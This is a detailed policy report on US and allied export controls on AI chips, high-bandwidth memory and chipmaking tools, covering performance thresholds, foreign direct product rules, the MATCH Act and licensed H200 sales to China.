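Memory matters so much because language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of a conventional model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much 57 times per second and an H100 48 times, so those are roughly the most tokens per second each chip can generate when serving one user. The arithmetic for one token takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 could do more than 2,000 times per second. Most of the H20's processing power would therefore be idle, as would an even larger share of the H100's.

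Operators of busy services improve on this by handling many requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. In this simplified example, the H20 runs out of processing power at about 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 can handle about 295. The H100 is also much quicker at processing a long prompt, because it can use its greater processing power to work on all the prompt's tokens at once. The H20 was therefore competitive with the H100 for an important part of running models, though not better overall, and a limit on TPP and density alone couldn't account for that.

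In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

### Controls on memory

BIS (2024) had already added 3A090.c, which controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip, when it is sold on its own. SK Hynix, working with AMD, made the first HBM chip in 2013, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, and high-performance AI chips now effectively require HBM.

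This control also uses density, because there is limited room for memory around a processor:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

The rules control high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7 GB/s per square millimeter. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some sales without a license if the density is below 3.3 and the seller has its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. HBM3 doesn't qualify because its density is more than twice that limit.

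The control mainly affects Chinese companies that design their own AI chips. Such a company might produce a processor with a high TPP but lack memory fast enough to supply it with data. However, 3A090.c doesn't cover memory packaged with a processor if processing is the combined chip's main function. Every H20 contained 96 gigabytes of HBM, so when Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, Chinese buyers could get the memory as part of a finished chip. BIS ruled out using this exception for memory attached to a small logic chip that serves only as its interface.

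The January 2026 policy on sales to China applies a memory bandwidth limit to finished AI chips. BIS reviews license applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X falls 81 points, or 0.4%, below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the number with that chip in mind. The B200 exceeds both limits.

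Of the two limits, TPP better predicts how well a chip trains models and processes long prompts, while memory bandwidth better predicts how quickly it can generate text. The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. Applicants must also report the chip's link speed, the amount of memory packaged with it and its peak power consumption, but BIS set no maximum for any of them. Link speed affects how well chips train a model together, and memory capacity determines how large a model each can hold.

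The lack of a limit on links also creates a possible gap. When a chip reaches some of its memory over an interconnect, BIS leaves that traffic out of total memory bandwidth if it already counts toward link speed. A designer could in principle move memory onto such an interconnect to keep the total under 6,500.

### How well the limits hold up

Manufacturers have designed chips to fit just under each version of the limits, including the H800, H20 and RTX 4090 D. The limits can still work when this happens. The H20, for example, was much weaker for training than the H800 it replaced. The limits work less well when they leave out something valuable, such as memory, because manufacturers then have a strong incentive to put as much of it as possible into the chip.

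The 2026 policy makes this harder. A chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant must explain any changes to the model's specifications. For each model, the total processing performance sent to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received. A chip made only for China would have no US sales to count. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* points out that the policy restricts both China-only versions and high-performance chips from smaller companies.

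Low-precision arithmetic weakens the limit in a subtler way. Many chips double their speed when the bit length halves, so their TPP stays the same. For example, the H20 does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8. When developers learn to train a model at 8 bits instead of 16 without losing much quality, they get nearly twice as much useful work from a chip with the same TPP, so the limit becomes more permissive without any change to the rule. BIS uses each chip's highest score across precisions, which guards against chips that are unusually fast at one precision but can't adjust for developers' progress in using other chips.

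Buyers can also combine many weaker chips. About 6.7 H20s match the rated processing speed of one H100. Together, at their rated power, they use nearly four times as much electricity, and the buyer needs more servers, networking and space. The density rule limits this only indirectly, by requiring chips outside the bands to use a lot of silicon for their processing speed.

A limit on the whole computer would be more direct. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, which can add up the performance of many chips in one machine. But a buyer can import chips separately and connect them later. Since 2022 BIS has also required licenses for certain items bound for supercomputers in China. That requirement helps only if the exporter knows or can find out what the buyer is building. The November 2026 rule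 on rented computing also sets an aggregate limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

### Should the limits move?

BIS has not raised the 4,800 TPP limit since October 2022, so a chip at the limit has gone from 30% of the H100's processing performance to 13% of the B200's. If the limit had doubled every 1.43 years, the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, it would now be about 36,000, the TPP of a B200.

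People who favor a fixed limit can reply that this is intended, since older chips remain useful in large numbers. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, which is, if anything, a reason to lower the limit over time. Chip designers plan years ahead and can rely on a fixed limit, while each scheduled revision would give companies another chance to lobby.

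One argument for raising the limit is that as chips improve, more gaming cards and workstations cross any fixed line, and BIS has to process paperwork for goods that few people consider dangerous. BIS has raised limits for similar reasons before. In 2023, the Adjusted Peak Performance limit for computers was about to rise from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops". ECRA also requires the government to keep evaluating whether its controls harm US technological leadership.

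BIS said in 2023 that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese organizations needed and China didn't make itself. Once Chinese factories can supply an equivalent chip in large numbers, that reason for refusing to sell the American one no longer applies.

The argument about ordinary products seems the weaker of the two, because BIS can exempt consumer goods without letting more powerful data-center chips through. Its rule for chips not sold for data centers already does part of this. Foreign competition is a better reason to raise a limit, but it supports tying the limit to what China can produce in quantity, and at what quality, rather than to Nvidia's latest release. A limit that rose automatically with the best American chip would bring back the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

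BIS has so far avoided any automatic adjustment. It said in 2023 that it might need to reevaluate its parameters over time, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported that observers expected updates at least once a year. But the TPP and density limits from October 2023 remain, and none of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November 2026 rule affects them. In January 2026, BIS changed how it treats applications to sell chips above those limits to China, but not the definition of a controlled chip. It can now approve chips with more than four times the TPP at which the upper band begins.

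## Chips and tools made abroad: US reach and partner-country rules

Almost all the chips above BIS's limits come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If US law covered only goods made in the United States or shipped from it, a Chinese company could have TSMC make an AI chip it had designed, or buy one from a European designer, without US approval. BIS prevents this with the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if its manufacturer used certain US technology, software or tools. The rule dates from 1959, and since 2020 BIS has written several new versions, each covering particular products and particular destinations or buyers.

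### From a German design to a US license

Suppose a company in Munich with no American owners or staff designs an AI chip with no American parts and a TPP of 6,000. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the company finds a buyer in Shanghai. The relevant version of the rule is the one for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR.

This version applies only to certain entries on the control list. The chip's TPP of 6,000 is above the 4,800 threshold, so it falls under one of those entries, 3A090.a. A much weaker chip would not be covered, no matter how much American equipment TSMC used to make it.

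The next test is how the companies designed and made the chip. The rule covers a chip that is the direct product of certain controlled US technology or software, and most designers lay out their circuits with software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Avoiding that software wouldn't help the Munich company, because the rule also covers a chip from a factory where even one essential machine is itself the product of US technology. TSMC's factories use many tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and nobody is known to make chips this advanced in large numbers without any American tools.

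The last test is the destination, and every country now meets it. The Diffusion Framework extended this version of the rule worldwide, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while deleting most of the rest of the framework. The Munich company's chip is therefore subject to the EAR as soon as TSMC has made it, even if it only goes to Munich.

That shipment needs no license based on destination, but the sale to Shanghai does, so a German company selling a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer has to apply to BIS in Washington. The agency would review the application with a presumption of denial, because its softer policy of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States.

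TSMC and its customers obey the rules because they depend on American suppliers. BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List for breaking the rules, which would cut the company off from American tools, spare parts and design software. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions.

The version BIS wrote for Huawei in 2020 is stricter because it has no performance limit. It covers almost any chip made with US tools if Huawei is a party to the sale or the chip will go into a Huawei product.

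### When the buyer's headquarters decide

Under the October 2022 rule, a Chinese internet company could generally still buy controlled chips for a data center outside China. BIS ended this a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the change as a worldwide license requirement for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Alibaba therefore needs a license to install controlled chips in Frankfurt, but a German company there does not.

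This test is simple to apply but fairly easy to get around. A Chinese investor with a large minority stake in a Singaporean company isn't normally its parent, and a start-up can move its head office abroad while its engineers stay where they are. BIS seems aware of the problem. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing, BIS tells data centers, foundries and exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in embargoed countries. But the license requirement still depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

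### How much American content is enough

American parts can also bring a foreign product under the EAR. Under the *de minimis* rule, exporters calculate:

US content share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ market value of the foreign-made item

Only US content that would itself need a license for the destination counts toward the threshold, which is usually 25% for China. If a Dutch company sells a $50 million machine containing $8 million of such content, the share is 16% and this rule doesn't cover the machine. If the machine contained $15 million, the share would be 30% and the company would need to follow US rules.

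BIS has set the threshold at zero for some goods, so a single controlled American part brings them under US rules. In October 2023 it did this for certain ASML immersion lithography machines when the buyer would use them to make advanced chips in China. These machines print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water. They are a generation behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but a chipmaker can print finer patterns with them by exposing each layer several times.

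BIS exempted machines from the zero threshold if the country they came from had put them on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML now applies to the Dutch government instead of BIS for permission to sell those models.

The November 2026 control on data centers has no *de minimis* level either. Morrison Foerster explains that a US-origin chip stays under the control after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

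### The dies that reached Huawei

The US had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC found that the die matched a design it was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

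Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Each 910C, Huawei's next model, contains two dies, so this would be enough for about a million chips before packaging losses. Reuters reported in April that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

The foreign direct product rule clearly covered these dies, but TSMC didn't know, or hadn't found out, who the real customer was. A foundry makes chips from a customer's design file, which doesn't have to identify the company that will end up with the chips. Although BIS had given foundries a list of warning signs in October 2023, they still relied heavily on what customers told them.

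In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS published broader measures in January 2025. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and issued the foundry due diligence rule. BIS said the rule answered companies' requests for clearer guidance, and that it wanted to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules" and make sure they vetted new customers.

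### What a foundry now has to show

The foundry rule establishes the presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. "Advanced" means made with a process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer, or with three-dimensional transistors, so the presumption covers many harmless chips, including those in phones.

A foundry can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved or "authorized" designer. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Authorized status was always meant to be temporary. An April 2026 rule gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval (BIS, 2026). After that date, an applicant keeps its authorized status for only 180 days.

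The alternative is to show that the chip is under the 30-billion-transistor limit. BIS accepts a count only from the company that packages the chip, which must be either an approved packaging company or the foundry itself, working outside China. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry can estimate this number without relying on the customer by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into each square millimeter. On a process that fits 100 million, a die passes if it is smaller than 300 square millimeters. This method overstates the count for most designs, so a foundry can use a more exact estimate in close cases. The limit applies to the total for all dies in a package, so a customer can't evade it by packaging several smaller dies together.

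An evader could still order small chips and connect them afterwards. 이 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that the November 2026 rule was meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from doing this at foundries in South Korea and Taiwan. BIS no longer accepts a transistor count for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must be approved or authorized.

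The tighter rules also burden honest companies. 이 writes that small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean and stand to lose business. The tightening makes sense as a response to the Sophgo case, but BIS must now vet more designers individually, and its licensing staff has barely grown in a decade.

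### Why the older multilateral list couldn't do this

Governments already had a forum for agreeing on such controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states and keeps common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which exports to allow. Extreme ultraviolet lithography was on the dual-use list, so the Dutch government had legal grounds to withhold a license for ASML's machines in 2019.

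But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Moscow was unlikely to agree to new controls on advanced chips. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia aren't members, so a new entry on the list wouldn't bind some of the places that matter most.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's purpose also did not suit US aims. Its members agreed at the start not to direct it against any state or group of states, whereas the United States wanted to hold back China. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, did target the Soviet bloc, and each member could veto another's proposed sale. Wassenaar members have no such veto, so even with a complete control list, the Dutch government could have approved an export that the United States wanted it to refuse.

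The United States therefore turned to the few countries whose companies made the essential tools. In January 2023 it reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, but none of the three governments published the terms.

### What the partners did

Japan moved first, requiring licenses from July 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories, which don't include China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, said Japan had no particular country in mind.

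The Dutch controls followed in September 2023 and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines and certain deposition tools. The government later withdrew part of a license it had given ASML for shipments to China. It added the two older immersion models to the controls in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

The European Union has a common dual-use list, but member states decide on licenses and can add national controls for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did. An updated EU list took effect in November 2025. It includes chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips that Wassenaar members had been unable to agree on.

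| Government | Main measures | Does the measure single out China? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, memory, chipmaking tools, named buyers, Americans' services | Yes |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking tools, from 2023 | No |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools, from 2023 | No |
| European Union | Common list with more chip tools and some chips, from 2025 | No |
| Taiwan | Approval for exports to 601 listed organizations, added in June 2025 | Not as a country, but lists Huawei and SMIC |
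| South Korea | Dual-use licenses; government approval to transfer "national core technologies" | No |
| Malaysia | Permits to export or transship US-origin AI chips, from July 2025 | No |
| Singapore | General dual-use controls; no separate AI chip rule | No |

Partners have mostly controlled tools, while the United States controls both tools and finished chips. This is partly because the Netherlands and Japan have toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, but no rival to Nvidia. South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, has no equivalent of the US control on selling it to China, but US law covers that memory through the foreign direct product rule. Singapore has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls but won't let companies use the country to evade them.

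The US and the Netherlands also give different reasons for their controls. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes controls on tools as central to countering China's plans to make advanced chips for its military and weapons programs. In a March 2023 letter to parliament that mentioned neither China nor ASML, the Dutch trade minister said the controls should keep Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted uses such as weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve the Netherlands' technological lead.

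The Dutch and Japanese rules were widely understood to be mainly about China, but their wording did not single it out. Neutral wording made the rules easier to defend under trade law and perhaps helped limit retaliation, though China announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, within days of the Dutch publication. It also gives officials more freedom. A Dutch official can approve one Chinese order and refuse another, whereas a US official often starts from a presumption of denial. The same wording would let a government refuse an export to any country if it had another reason to worry about the use.

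### Exemptions for aligned countries

BIS doesn't always use its full legal authority over exports from countries that have their own controls. The December 2024 rule created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools, under which one chip made with US technology can bring an entire foreign machine under the EAR. Since nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, BIS could have taken over licensing for much of the world's chipmaking tool industry. Instead it exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption doesn't cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

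An exempt toolmaker follows its own government's export rules. A toolmaker in Singapore that ships the same kind of machine to China has to apply to BIS for a license, even if the machine is not American. The exemption rewards governments BIS considers aligned, but it doesn't require their controls to match US ones item by item. American toolmakers complain about this, and Congress has taken up their complaint.

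Another exemption does require matching controls. In September 2024 BIS restricted quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and technology for the newest type of transistor, and created a license exception for trade in these items with countries that adopt equivalent controls. Like-minded governments can then build a common control list without waiting for Russia to agree.

US export rules can depend on who owns a factory as well as where it is. Samsung and SK Hynix make large quantities of memory in China, and in 2023 BIS gave them open-ended permission to send US tools to their factories there. BIS withdrew that permission at the end of 2025 and switched to annual approvals. This gives the US government regular leverage over both companies, while South Korea, their home country, has been cautious about joining the controls.

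In December 2025 the Trump administration's State Department also launched Pax Silica, a wider partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing. The declaration can help governments coordinate investment, but it isn't binding and controls no exports, so it can't close a gap in licensing.

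In its November 2026 rule, BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

### The MATCH Act

The largest remaining gap is the servicing of machines already in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even models they can no longer sell there. Chinese chipmakers can also still buy older immersion machines. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, says Chinese firms have imported hundreds of them and use repeated exposures to make advanced chips.

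The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press allies to close this gap and have the United States close it if they don't. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, and the House's final version of the annual defense bill includes it, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The details below come from the bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Lawmakers have since amended it.

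Within 60 days of enactment, officials would have to list the covered equipment and factories. The equipment would include any tool that China and other "countries of concern" can't produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It would have to include every DUV immersion machine, whatever its precision. An amendment removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The factories would include any that make advanced chips in China and all those belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Existing foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's, would be exempt.

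The United States would then ask each allied country that makes such tools to do two things:

- refuse licenses for the listed equipment to anywhere in China, apart from the exempt plants;
- refuse licenses for practically anything made with US technology to the listed factories, and for servicing there.

The allies would have 150 days. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps that the United States could verify.

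If an ally declined, BIS would have to impose the same restrictions on that country's companies. The bill removes the *de minimis* threshold for this purpose, so any controlled American content would be enough for US rules to apply, and it presumes that chips inside a foreign machine come from US technology. BIS could also restrict what a toolmaker does with American components it can't easily replace. ASML, for example, gets light sources for its machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. The bill's definition of servicing covers remote software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process.

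An ally that later adopted matching controls could regain its exemption, but would lose it again if it weakened them. The House text would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as close to permanent because no president could reverse it alone.

### The allies' case and the American reply

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose business too.

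The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty, which it says is its main objection, and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma argues that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies sell to China. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reports that Sjoerdsma cut short an official visit in December to press the point in Washington. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has likewise said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on each other.

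Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This argument has some merit, because ASML's sales pay for its research, and a Chinese chipmaker that can't get a foreign tool has a strong reason to buy a domestic one and help its maker improve it.

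The bill's sponsors reply that they have already tried persuasion. One supporter, whose endorsement Senator Ricketts (2026) published with the bill, wants allies to align their controls "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary". Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to put American toolmakers on equal terms with foreign competitors, who kept business in China that the Americans gave up. That commercial complaint is fair, but letting the Americans resume those sales would address it equally well, so the security case has to rest on how the restrictions would affect Chinese chipmaking.

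Supporters expect the servicing ban to have a large effect because chipmaking tools need constant calibration and new parts, and the toolmakers keep engineers at their customers' factories full-time. FDD Action thinks the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, and ChinaTalk cites experts who say the machines might stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could change employers. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to the standard needed for advanced chips. Parts are harder to replace, but ChinaTalk finds the bill unclear on whether, for example, a Japanese company could still deliver a new laser for an ASML machine. The April text looks stricter, since it would ban nearly all items for the listed factories, not only complete machines. Chinese suppliers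 might still provide some substitutes. China would have the most trouble with lithography, so much of the bill's effect depends on ASML.

An earlier US attempt to force allies to comply went badly. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is weak because the United States has negotiated over chip tools for years, and the Netherlands and Japan have tacitly accepted US jurisdiction in some smuggling cases. It also argues that the bill threatens allied companies but not allied security.

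The threat is less convincing if the Dutch refuse to comply. Intel, Micron and TSMC's factories in Arizona all need ASML's machines, so Washington could hardly blacklist the company without damaging the US chip industry. It could fine ASML or restrict particular components, which would hurt the company but leave room for a long dispute. In 2023, BIS claimed authority over two ASML models and offered to step back if the Netherlands controlled them, which it did within a year. That precedent is more encouraging for the MATCH Act's supporters, but it involved only two older machines, while the bill would cover every immersion machine and the servicing of those already installed.

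Some American lawmakers also want changes. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has called the bill too broad. If it becomes law in late December with its original deadlines, the allies will have until about the end of May 2027 to adopt the controls themselves, or until late August with the extension.

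## How sales to China are refused, allowed and bargained over

A chip above BIS's limits needs a license to go to China, but the limits don't determine whether BIS will grant one. Since April 2025, officials have changed their policy on granting these licenses several times, partly because of trade talks with Beijing.

### From refusal to a share of the revenue

BIS kept the presumption of denial it adopted in 2022, but it did not require a license for the weaker H20 chip until April 2025, under the Trump administration. Nvidia had already built a large stock of H20s for Chinese buyers, so it took a $4.5 billion charge.

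The administration reversed itself about three months later. It began reviewing applications to sell the H20 in late July and soon licensed sales to some Chinese customers, according to a transcript of Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call published by AlphaStreet. In return, Nvidia and its rival AMD were to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

The legal basis for the 15% share was doubtful, because ECRA forbids BIS to charge fees for license applications and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that the government had still not published a regulation putting the share into effect. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues allowed, but it sold only about $50 million worth. By then, Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors"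 in the chip, which the company denied, and had discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to "approved customers" in China, with the government taking 25%. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that Trump had discussed the idea with advisers for weeks, and that he said Xi Jinping responded favorably when told of it.

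The government collects this share differently, through a 25% import tariff. Nvidia sends the chips from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges the tariff when they arrive, although it could ship them directly, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Officials probably chose this route because a tariff on imports is easier to defend than a tax on exports. Tom's Hardware points out that the detour also leaves shipping records that US inspectors can check. Under either arrangement, the government has a financial reason to approve sales, alongside any security reasons to refuse them.

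### What each condition in the January rule protects

BIS put the H200 decision into a regulation in January 2026. Officials review applications case by case and can turn one down even when the exporter meets every condition. If an exporter can't make the required certifications, its application still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

**Enough US supply.** The exporter must certify that filling the Chinese order won't delay a US order for any of its advanced chips, including models it doesn't sell to China. It must also certify that making the chips won't take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

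This requirement would be hard to satisfy if read strictly. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least early 2028, and TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. But BIS lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account. If every customer already waits months for chips, a wait of several months is arguably normal.

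The 50% cap limits China to half of US shipments of each chip model, which protects the American lead in quantity. If Americans have bought a million H200s since the chip went on sale, customers in China and Macau together can buy up to 500,000.

The calculation of the cap includes the large American purchases of 2024 and 2025, so the cap was generous from the start. It should now grow slowly, since US customers mostly want newer chips. But each model has its own cap, so Chinese buyers could reach the limit for the H200 and then buy AMD's MI325X. The cap also doesn't cover Chinese-made chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it can't guarantee any particular ratio between the two countries' total computing power.

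**Testing in the United States.** The tests guard against a seller shipping better chips than the license describes. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It picks its own sample from a batch and checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. If BIS stops accepting a laboratory, exporters that use it lose case-by-case review until they find another. The tests show what a chip can do when it leaves the country, which is probably the easiest part of the rule to verify.

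**Customer checks** are meant to keep military and intelligence users from using the chips, including remotely. The buyer has to explain how it will screen its customers and guard the building where the chips are kept. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which rents out computing and publishes many of its models, from freely releasing a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

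BIS will have great difficulty enforcing the January rule, which depends on Chinese buyers knowing who will ultimately use the chips and reporting it truthfully. BIS argued in 2022 that military-civil fusion made it hard to know who would ultimately use a chip in China.

### What China was allowed to buy, and what arrived

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. China's customs service then blocked the chips. Two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total. Beijing hesitated because it wanted to meet domestic demand for AI chips without hurting its own chip industry, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A source quoted in HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA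 H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* said some companies with permission still didn't order because they found the terms too restrictive.

Washington was slow as well. On February 24 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The next day Nvidia said it had a license to export a small number (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026)). By mid-May about ten companies had licenses, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, for a total of up to about 750,000, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

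| Stage in 2026 | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported in January | About 2,000,000 |
| Beijing's conditional clearance in January | More than 400,000 |
| Maximum under US licenses in May | About 750,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by September | About 20,000 |

In the quarter that ended in July, H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, or under $890 million. The Chinese government told buyers to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, The Next Web reports, but regulators let companies send them to Hong Kong. Engineers in Shenzhen or Beijing can use a Hong Kong data center over a network, so the rule is somewhat inconvenient for buyers but doesn't reduce their computing power much.

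Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a rough price of $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips. These sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centers that quarter. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had none in its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

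Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that the Chinese government "has not let them" buy the chips. He had an interest in saying so, since critics were attacking his department for approving the sales, but the numbers are mostly consistent with his claim. If the price above is about right, Nvidia delivered less than a fifth of what the May licenses allowed. Beijing's limits held back sales more than American refusals did, at least between May and October.

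### Rare earths and the trade talks

China also has a bottleneck it can use. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and many factory machines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it couldn't get enough magnets.

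The United States answered by stopping sales of chip design software to China. After negotiators met in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare-earth licenses and the United States allowed the software sales again. The H20 reversal came in July, and Lutnick said publicly that it was part of the magnet agreement. Biden's officials had refused to bargain over chip controls in trade talks, saying the controls were a matter of national security.

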